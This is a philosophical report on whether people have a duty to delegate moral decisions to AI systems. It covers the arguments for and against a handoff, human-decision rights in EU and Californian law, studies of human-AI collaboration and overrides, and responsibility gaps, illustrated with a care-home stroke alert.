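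We can use the upper limit of the second guess to calculate how confident we would need to be in a handoff. If a successful handoff is worth 100, unguided human control 10 and a failed handoff 0, handing off is the better gamble when its chance of success is above 10%. But if failure would be as bad as success would be good, because the machines filled the universe with suffering, its value is −100 and the required chance rises to 55%. The essay argues that handoff might benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say. The same numbers would multiply the harm if it went wrong, so we can't use them to justify handoff until we know how likely it is to succeed.

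Even a very favourable gamble would not by itself create an obligation. Some moral views require people to bring about the best available future, and on those views little more is needed to establish an obligation. On others, people may refuse a better future if reaching it would mean taking power from those who haven't agreed to give it up. Raz's independence condition raises the same issue for a whole society, since people may have reason to govern themselves even if others would do it better. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, but does not argue for this at length in the essay.

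The essay is also mainly about whether to hand off, not when. Current systems don't meet its conditions, so it implies no present duty to hand off anything. Its practical advice for now is to build AI systems with a virtuous character, bring them into important deliberations early and be wary of measures that might rule out handoff for good.

One of the routes it favours rests on a different duty, the duty to give digital minds political rights. If digital minds had these rights and greatly outnumbered people, they would end up making most decisions. But people would owe them the rights because they were conscious beings with interests, even if they judged worse than humans, just as adults keep the vote whether or not they use it wisely. The argument from deference, by contrast, could apply to a machine with no inner life, as long as its verdicts were better.

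### If there are no moral facts

The idea of a better moral judge is easiest to understand if moral realism is true, which means roughly that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. The expert then has a better chance of finding the answer, as with Tartu. Bentham's Bulldog expects good reflective machines to reach the best future if realism is true and the compromise if it isn't. The essay approves of Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which has a similar structure. Under that guidance, Claude should follow a true universal ethics if there is one, otherwise whatever consensus would emerge from the growth of humanity's moral traditions, and failing that, the ideals in the document itself.

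The essay proposes that, if there are no moral facts, machines should decide as a parliament would. Suppose that, after ideal reflection, 50% of people would favour the greatest total welfare, 30% would give moral weight only to effects on particular people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeded a certain level. The three groups would hold seats in those proportions. The first group could then block every proposal under simple majority voting, but not under a rule that let each group win on the issues it cared about most. The machines would therefore need a voting rule before they could begin, and no moral fact would determine which rule was right.

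Some people might not want to follow the machines' conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog replies with the example of someone about to drink a liquid that she would refuse if she knew it was poisoned. She already has a reason not to drink it, and similarly people have reason to pursue what they would care about after reflection. But learning about the poison would serve an aim the woman already has, which is to stay alive, whereas moral reflection can change the aims themselves. An environmentalist might learn that she would no longer care about forests after a thousand years of excellent philosophy. If it is a moral fact that forests don't matter, she may be wrong to care about them. Otherwise, it is much less clear why she should defer now to the person she would become.

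A more modest duty to defer doesn't depend on realism. Adam already wants to respect his father's wishes and be fair to the three patients. When he is exhausted and frightened, a machine could be better than he is at working out what those commitments require. By his own standards, he could then have a duty to defer to it. But a son with different commitments might need a different machine, and neither son would have a duty to defer to the other's.

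## Views on which a human must keep the final decision

The arguments from complexity, safety and deference all rest on how good a decision-maker's decisions are. Some philosophers think the person affected by a decision can also have a claim about who makes it. On the strict version, she is entitled to have a human decide, however well a machine would do it. On a moderate version, people may have a duty to ask a good machine for advice, but never a duty to let it decide.

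### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the strict view partly because of his own program. ELIZA, which he wrote in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was appalled that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

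In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum's first reply was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that need wisdom. This reply depends on the technology of the day, and anyone who shares Moor's approach would answer it by examining the machine's record. His second reply would apply however much computers improved. He thought a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns because a computer does not live a human life, and he concluded that it is wrong to put one in a role that calls for respect, understanding or love between people.

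He relied partly on the disgust that he thought any civilised person would feel at such a substitution. This gives a reader who doesn't feel that disgust little reason to agree. If a machine gave a defendant exactly the sentence that a wise judge would have given, it is not obvious what the defendant would have lost.

### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, tries to identify what is lost when a machine makes the decision. She assumes for the sake of argument that the machine always reaches the same conclusions as human experts, so the two are equally accurate. She considers decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a judge sentencing a defendant to life in prison or a doctor choosing a patient's treatment.

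The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every person is entitled to *recognition respect*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect we owe people simply because they are persons.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, respecting her in this way requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision for her in particular, knowing what it will mean for her life.
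3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A person who merely reports the machine's output does not do it either.
5. Therefore delegating such a decision denies the affected person respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks the problem would remain even if a court treated all defendants alike by sending them to the same unbiased machine, because no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal in a vulnerable position. Even if machines could one day bear moral weight, she writes, we would have to ask whether people may hand their responsibilities to an agent that does not stand in the same relationships as they do.

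Susienka also argues that delegation affects the people who delegate. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to someone in front of her may start to doubt the law. If a machine decides instead, by predicting what judges would do under current precedent, nobody has that occasion for doubt. Susienka fears that citizens who stop making such decisions will also stop feeling responsible for their society.

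Her case is weaker where it relies on individual treatment. She objects that machines judge people by statistics, but her claim that probabilities give no information about any individual case is too strong. If nine in ten patients with a certain tumour survive an operation, that is a good reason for a particular patient to have it, and a human surgeon would rely on the same figure. Susienka can fairly demand that the decision-maker also consider what is unusual about the patient, which a machine might do well or badly.

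The second step matters most. Most people would want a judge to take a life sentence seriously. This could be because seriousness makes mistakes less likely, or because the judge owes it to the defendant even if it doesn't change the outcome, just as people owe condolences to a bereaved family. Only the second explanation supports the strict view. It is somewhat plausible for a life sentence but hardly plausible for a parking fine, so Susienka limits her claim to some high-stakes cases and leaves the public to decide which ones.

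She also treats hurried decisions, such as those in driverless cars, separately. The old woman in the bathroom is therefore a borderline case. The argument applies to her because the care company has taken on a duty to look after her, but on a bad night a nurse with several other alerts on her screen can hardly reflect on what a phone call would mean for that particular mother and daughter.

### The limits that Misselhorn draws

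Catrin Misselhorn thinks that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense, but she accepts them only in some roles. She proposes that moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it, that they should not decide whether people live or die, and that humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

The second limit clearly rules out autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill. Misselhorn thinks it may also count against driverless cars. To get the best results from unavoidable crashes, engineers might have to specify in advance whom the car should hit, which to her resembles defining legitimate targets. This objection is weaker for a car that only brakes as hard as it can, because it has no list of targets. The safety record described earlier also comes overwhelmingly from avoiding crashes. If the limit ruled out driverless cars altogether, it would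 protect people from a rare kind of decision but lead to many more injuries.

She bases these limits on an idea from Kant, that morality may be a practice in which people make claims on one another and answer them with reasons. A functional agent cannot really take part in this practice, so delegating a moral decision to it could be objectionable even if people did it only once.

She would allow such machines in some areas, including care. She describes software that learns how an elderly user ranks privacy against health risks and then acts on that ranking, rather like a moral prosthesis. She thinks it should serve only people who can still make basic decisions about their own lives, and that nobody should have to accept it. On this view, a machine could decide whether to ring the daughter as long as the mother's own values settled the matter. But the mother sounds muddled on the night in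 question, so the software would also have to assess whether she can still make those basic decisions.

### How far the law protects a human decision

European and American lawmakers have written versions of these ideas into law, though with many exceptions. The oldest of the three main examples is Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly, as a refusal of credit typically does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.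 Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Much depends on how "solely" is interpreted. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

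Article 22 may soon become weaker. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, compares the current text with a rewrite proposed by the European Commission. The rewrite would replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi strongly opposes the change. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing text still applies.

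Once its rules apply, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But the article does not give the affected person a right to a human decision, and an overseer who can stop the system may satisfy it without having considered that person's case.

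California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it *primarily*, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the result. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

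| | What it covers | What a human must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU data protection regulation | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision, unless an exception applies; intervene on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Any right of the affected person to a human decision |
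| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate any decision that rests primarily on a system's output | Hiring, pay and promotion; some union agreements; some federal aircraft and defence work |

According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, and independent contractors as well as employees. The law that passed also has a weak corroboration rule, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a warehouse system recommends dismissing a man because his scanner recorded forty idle minutes, a manager could confirm the forty minutes without learning that the scanner was broken.

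None of these laws fully adopts the strict view. Article 22 comes closest, but a person can give up its protection by consenting, and its remedies suit decisions that can be undone, such as a bank's decision on a loan. A right to contest the care system's decision is of little use once the daughter's phone has rung. Another Californian law, AB 1979, goes further in medicine. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A Californian hospital with a very accurate system might therefore have a moral reason to delegate decisions to it but be legally barred from doing so.

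### When the affected person prefers the machine

If we owe the affected person a human decision, she should presumably be able to decline it. Suppose human judges wrongly jail 80 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine wrongly jails 50. Requiring a human decision for everyone, out of respect for them, would then put 30 more innocent people in prison for every 1,000 defendants. Many defendants might reasonably say they would feel more respected by a court that got their case right.

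Susienka accepts part of this reply. She allows that someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine, and she does not want to prevent people who want one from having one. She also grants that delegation could be the best option all things considered, although something of moral value would still be lost. In this report's terms, she defends a weighty *pro tanto* duty to provide a human decision, which is compatible with an all-things-considered obligation to delegate where the machine is much better.

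Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes the reply further. His article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) concludes that no general right to a human decision is justified, although Susienka lists him among the advocates of one. He finds that accuracy, participation, individual treatment and harm to others are all insufficient grounds for such a right. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated machine decision*.

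Experiments on public attitudes lend some support to both sides. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that participants disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. They objected less if the machine only gave advice. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated human judges as fairer than machine judges, but the gap shrank when the machine held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. The gap seemed to come mostly from beliefs that a human would be more accurate and thorough. If so, many people who ask for a human judge want a good decision, and might change their minds after seeing the machine's record.

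If people can waive the right to a human decision, their choices affect one another. If 95% of defendants chose the machine, the state would train few judges, and the remaining 5% might get inexperienced ones. This is a reason to keep some human courts open even if most people don't use them, but it doesn't justify forcing the majority to accept a less accurate decision. The choice is also not the defendant's alone if the decision affects other people's safety. A man accused of beating his wife may prefer a lenient human judge, but she also has an interest in an accurate bail decision.

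### Advisers that leave the decision to people

On the moderate position, a human uses the machine but still makes the decision, just as the tugboat captains could have used a radio and still made their own decisions. Philosophers have designed two rather different machines for this role.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe an artificial adviser that would leave the final decision to its user. They start from Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal interest in the outcome, is free from passion and is always consistent. For Firth, what is right is what such an observer would approve of. The adviser would be similarly detached and consistent, but it would reason from its user's own principles and values. After the user tells it what she cares about, it would gather and process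 the relevant information and recommend the option that fits her values best, which she could accept or reject.

For example, a night nurse might tell the adviser that she puts a resident's refusal first unless there are signs of a stroke. The adviser could point out that the woman in the bathroom has slurred two words, which by the nurse's own rule is a reason to ring. It could also remind her that she rang for a man in the same condition last Tuesday, and ask what is different now. The adviser can thus correct her ignorance, tiredness and inconsistency. It is less able to correct bad values, because it would give equally good advice to a nurse who mainly wants a quiet shift.

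Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, the machine does most of the reasoning and she need only accept or refuse the result. Their assistant does not start from a fixed set of values and tries to improve her reasoning by questioning it in conversation, as Socrates did. It supplies facts, asks her to clarify her concepts, looks for gaps in her logic, and tests whether her judgement is ethically plausible. It also warns her about her limitations, such as the effects of fatigue, and advises her on how to carry out her decisions.

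The Socratic assistant fits better with Hills's view that people should understand the reasons for their moral judgements, but it is much slower. A nurse has no time for a Socratic conversation while somebody may be lying on a bathroom floor. The company could still use the assistant to train her, or to help its managers decide what the alert system should do.

The two designs lead to different duties. If people must consult a machine because its verdicts are better than theirs, that duty applies only to an adviser that gives verdicts. A duty to use the Socratic assistant would depend on whether people decide better after it has questioned them, which researchers would have to test separately.

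### Do people decide better with a machine's advice?

The moderate position is most attractive if a human and a machine together outperform either alone, because then nobody would have to choose between accuracy and human control. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) examined this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the machine alone.

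The average combines two opposite results. When the humans were better than the machine, the two together did better than the humans alone, but when the machine was better, they did worse than the machine alone. Two of the experiments illustrate this.

| Share of correct answers | Humans alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

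A plausible explanation is that people need some skill of their own to know when the machine is wrong. Explaining the machine's answer or showing its confidence level made no clear difference on average. Combinations of people and machines did relatively better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but few of the experiments tested such tasks, and moral decisions are a different kind of task. The meta-analysis also mostly covers older systems that classify images or predict outcomes, so it doesn't establish how people work with later language models.

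In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or with the usual sources alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, though with only six cases the uncertainty was large (2 to 30 points). The doctors who had GPT-4 thus gained almost nothing from a model that was apparently better at the task than they were. However, they had received no special training in using it, while the researchers had carefully written the instructions GPT-4 was given when it worked alone.

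Later trials found larger benefits. In 2025 Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on cases about treating and managing patients, which often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. The same year, in *From Tool to Teammate*, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and set out where the two differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the system's diagnosis before giving their own, 82% if they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show that this was better than clinicians using it in either order.

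Consulting can therefore capture much of the benefit if people design the process well. These trials don't show that the doctors added anything to the machine's answers, perhaps partly because the trials used written cases. A doctor at the bedside can notice things that nobody has entered into the system, such as a patient's fear of her husband.

Studies of real practice give the moderate position more support. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 on 39,849 patient visits. A program checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians made every decision. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. OpenAI supplied the model, so it had an interest in the result. The study also did not show that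 patients recovered better.

In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, a machine scored the scans of about half of the more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists read the scans with high scores, and one read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists normally read every scan. The group with machine support had 29% more cancers detected and needed 44% fewer readings. Results from 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in that group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Humans kept the final decision on every scan, but the machine's score determined how many radiologists read it. Neither this trial nor the one in Nairobi tested a machine alone, so they show that consulting a machine is better than not consulting one, but not whether delegating the decision to it would be better still.

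Consulting can also go badly because the person asking leaves something out. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. They often gave the model incomplete information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answer, and a duty to consult would do little for people who can't consult effectively.

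### How far people follow moral advice

These studies concern medical facts, where advice can usually be checked against whether the patient recovers. Moral advice is harder to check, and experiments suggest that it easily sways people. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how they asked. They showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers, then asked them to judge such a dilemma. The participants' judgements shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About four in five nevertheless said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

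A person who doesn't notice the machine's influence can't correct for it. She may believe she only consulted the machine when its advice determined her decision. Still, a shift in the average doesn't mean that everyone followed the advice, and people may hold firmer views about their own parents than about strangers on a railway track.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of people, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its opinion contained no information. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, which made their results considerably worse. Some doubt was reasonable, because the images were hard to identify.

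Whether people follow the advice also depends on what it says. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) let participants earn more money by lying about the roll of a die. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty had no detectable effect. The results were similar whether a machine or a human had written the advice. This is a discouraging result for moral advice, because people most need it when the right choice is unwelcome.

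People also say they distrust such advisers. In four experiments published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, particularly when the advice was to sacrifice one person for the greater good. But an adviser that people distrust can still strongly influence them. A nurse may distrust the system in general and still follow it during a night shift if it gives her a definite answer when she has no other guidance.

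### Why the duty to consult may not be stable

The evidence creates a dilemma for the moderate position. Suppose the company must have its nurses consult the software because residents come to less harm that way, but the nurses keep the final say. If they sometimes override the software and their overrides do more harm than good, the same concern for the residents is a reason to stop the overrides, which turns the duty to consult into a duty to delegate. If they never override it, the software already makes all the decisions and the nurses have the final say in name only.

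When a decision has two options, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding therefore helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 out of 1,000 cases, and a nurse overrides it 60 times and is right in 20 of them. She removes 20 errors and adds 40, so the total rises to 70. If she had overridden it 10 times and been right in 8, the total would have fallen to 44.

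Human overrides often make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who received an algorithm's recommendations about whom to release before trial. When they departed from the recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. The moderate position would work well if every judge were in that 10%, but a court can't identify those judges without first allowing many bad overrides.

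Claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna are a notorious example of the other side of the dilemma. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer program flagged them as not matching the company's rules. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If the figure is right, the doctors legally had the final decision, but they can't have made it in any sense that would matter to the patients.

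Training doesn't reliably prevent people from following an AI's wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave a language model's advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice.

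A nurse who seldom overrides the software may be checking it carefully and finding that it is usually right. The care company could find out whether she is by inserting 100 wrong recommendations into training shifts, just as airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. If she caught 70 of the errors, her final say would be real even if she rarely used it on ordinary nights, but if she caught only 3, the company could not honestly tell residents that a human decides.

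### What could justify keeping a veto

A defender of the moderate position can restrict overrides to cases where the human has information that the machine lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula might predict quite accurately that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, the nurse may know that the woman's daughter is in hospital herself, so ringing her would be pointless. Requiring the nurse to name such a fact before overriding the software would prevent many overrides based only on a feeling. It would also prevent some good overrides, since an experienced nurse can hear from someone's voice that something is wrong before she can say what it is.

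Another option is to divide the cases between humans and machines. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists a machine's predictions for chest X-rays and found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image. Unless people could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to assign each X-ray to either the machine or a radiologist, and seldom to both. This keeps human decisions where humans are better, but delegates the remaining cases to the machine.

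Even an inaccurate veto can be worth having, as in the chess example, if some mistakes are much worse than others. If one missed emergency is as bad as 42 unwanted calls, a nurse who adds a call that the software would not have made does more good than harm if she is right more than once in 43 times. A nurse who cancels a call needs to be right more than 42 times in 43. The company could therefore let her add calls freely but not cancel them. California's rule on dismissals is similarly one-sided. It lets a reviewer stop the employer from using the system's output against a worker, but does not let the reviewer turn a favourable output into a dismissal. If wrongly firing a worker is much worse than wrongly keeping him, the rule can be justified even if reviewers are often mistaken.

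The two vetoes protect different things. The Californian reviewer can only spare the worker something he would hate, while the nurse can only add the phone call that the old woman has asked everyone not to make. A veto designed for her safety would therefore make it more likely that someone disregards her wishes. She might prefer a nurse who can cancel calls, even at extra risk to herself.

The strict view avoids the first half of the dilemma because it never depended on greater accuracy. If a judge owes the defendant a human decision, somewhat more frequent mistakes may be acceptable, provided they are not too many or too grave. The second half applies fully, because a judge who signs whatever the machine recommends has not borne the weight of the decision. Susienka herself doubts that a power to override is enough, given the pressure on people to conform. She cites Karen Yeung's warning,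 in a Council of Europe report, that such overseers may mainly serve to absorb blame.

Both views therefore need people who actually consider each case. If a nurse needs five minutes to think about an alert and the four hundred flats produce 150 alerts a night, the company needs twelve and a half hours of nursing time. One nurse on an eight-hour shift can either spend about three minutes on every alert or give 96 of them the full five minutes and leave the other 54 to the software.

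## Who is responsible once a decision has been delegated

Suppose the old woman's alert is one of the 54 that go to the software. It weighs the confusion in her voice against her wish that nobody ring her daughter, and decides to wait. She has had a stroke. Her daughter finds her at nine the next morning, alive but unable to speak, and asks the care company who decided not to ring her. The nurse never saw the alert, and nobody else was on duty.

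The objection from responsibility is that the daughter's question sometimes has no good answer. Whoever makes a decision that seriously harms someone owes that person an explanation, and deserves blame if the decision was careless or unfair. But a machine can't owe anybody anything, and the people around it may have done nothing wrong. A duty to delegate would then be a duty to create harms for which nobody is responsible. Someone who makes this objection can accept that the software misses fewer strokes than the nurses do, but rejects the third premise of the argument for delegation, that this advantage outweighs every other moral reason.

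Responsibility for a harm has several parts, and people may be able to fulfil some but not others. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), a European Commission report on driverless cars distinguished five gaps. In the old woman's case, there may be nobody who can publicly explain the decision (an accountability gap), nobody who deserves blame (a culpability gap) and nobody who pays for her care (a compensation gap). Before the stroke, perhaps nobody had the job of preventing such mistakes (an obligation gap), or nobody at the company was inclined to take responsibility for what the software did (a virtue gap).

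The company can close some of these gaps by buying insurance and by giving a named manager the job of checking the software's decisions and explaining them to families. But it can't make someone deserve blame by assigning it to them. If a manager agreed to take the blame for all the software's mistakes in return for an extra $5,000 a year, the daughter would have someone to be angry at, but he wouldn't deserve the blame.

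### When nobody did anything wrong

Responsibility usually requires, among other things, control over the outcome and knowledge of what one's action might lead to. A nurse lacks the relevant knowledge if she gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, and if she spills the drug because somebody knocks her arm, she lacks control.

With a simple machine, people can usually trace a harm back to someone who controlled the result and could foresee it. If a timer in the flat phones the daughter after sixty minutes without movement, whoever chose sixty minutes instead of thirty meets both conditions. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this tracing can fail with learning machines, because a machine that changes its behaviour with experience may come to follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict. As Danaher describes it, Matthias's dilemma is that people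 must either accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what such machines do or give up the convenience of using them.

Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, and the commander couldn't control what it chose to attack. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that an army fights justly only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

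The cases that worry Matthias differ from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and a failure to follow up accident reports. Several people did their jobs badly there, whereas in Matthias's cases everyone may have done their job well. Outsiders can't always tell which kind of case they are looking at, and a company with many careless employees has an obvious motive to say that its machine was unpredictable.

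### One missed stroke

Suppose an investigation finds that the software had learned to give the woman's slurred speech less weight because she had sounded muddled after taking a sleeping pill on eleven nights in the previous eight months, and had been fine each time. On the night of the stroke, noise from the bathroom fan also masked part of what she said.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a similar accident in a well-run care home. A robot helps residents out of their chairs, adapting its pressure and speed to each of them. When a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Its developers had worked with physical therapists to make it safe, and the home's manager, David, had been introducing such technology successfully for years.

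The developers of the care software wrote its learning procedure, but not the rule it ended up applying to this woman's voice. They could have asked whether a system that gets used to a person's habits would also get used to her warning signs. If they never tested for this, and a test would have been cheap, they were negligent under Hand's rule and there is no responsibility gap. If they tested the software on 2,000 recordings and the fault never appeared, it is hard to say what they should have done differently.

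The care company controlled whether the software ran and which alerts it received. The company couldn't have known that the software would fail this woman on this night. But its own records showed that the software missed about four emergencies a year, so the company knew that some residents would be harmed in roughly this way. Arguments for a responsibility gap often omit this kind of knowledge. A company that installs a learning system in four hundred flats may be unable to predict any particular mistake but still know quite accurately how many to expect.

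The nurse was dealing with other residents, so she had neither control nor knowledge. The company may still be tempted to blame her, particularly if her contract says that she supervises the system. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The nurse would absorb the blame for an accident she couldn't prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

That leaves the software, which made the decision. The company can correct or delete it, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would count this as holding it accountable. This may protect the other residents, but it does little for the daughter. Porter thinks that today's machines bear no moral responsibility, but that future machines might bear a small share if they cared about others.

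If the developers and the company were careful, nobody in this case seems to deserve blame. This is awkward for defenders of a duty to delegate, because the duty arises only once people have tested a machine thoroughly and found that it decides better than they do. The more carefully they test it, the less likely anyone is to deserve blame for its remaining mistakes.

### Answering for the decision to delegate

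The company's one relevant decision was to hand over alerts like this one to the software. Arthur Kuflik's *Computers in Control* (1999) asks in its subtitle whether such a step is a rational transfer of authority or an irresponsible abdication of autonomy. He thinks people can reasonably defer to a computer with greater expertise, but can't reasonably give up responsibility for overseeing it. They must check from time to time that it is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to take the authority back. On this view, nobody at the company had to review the woman's alert that night, but somebody should have checked the software's decisions often enough to notice that it was giving less and less weight to slurred speech.

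Porter calls David a low-level principal because he delegated the lifting to the robot on the spot. The people who designed the robot, set limits on it and approved it are high-level principals. None of them controlled the robot when it hurt Tom, but they all took part in the decision to delegate, and Porter traces responsibility back to that decision. Similarly, people hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he could not control his car at the time, because he could control how much he drank beforehand.

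The driver, however, did something wrong at nine, whereas David may never have done anything wrong. Porter deals with this difference by separating two kinds of responsibility, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Tom's injury is *attributable* to David and the designers, meaning it is a proper basis for judging them morally. They are *blameworthy* only if that judgement goes against them. By Porter's strict standard, even principals who weren't negligent are to blame if they considered only how likely and severe the harm was and left out other moral values, or if their purpose in using the robot didn't justify the risk.

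Someone who had a duty to delegate a decision does not seem to be to blame for delegating it. If the company was obliged, all things considered, to let the software decide, it did what it ought to have done, and on Porter's account its purpose presumably justified the risk. The stroke is still attributable to the company. It owes the daughter an account of why it uses the software, what the software did and what will change, and probably money and an apology. Ross's example of someone who breaks a promise to help at an accident is similar. So is the case of a surgeon whose patient dies in a well-chosen operation, who may deserve no blame but still has to see the family.

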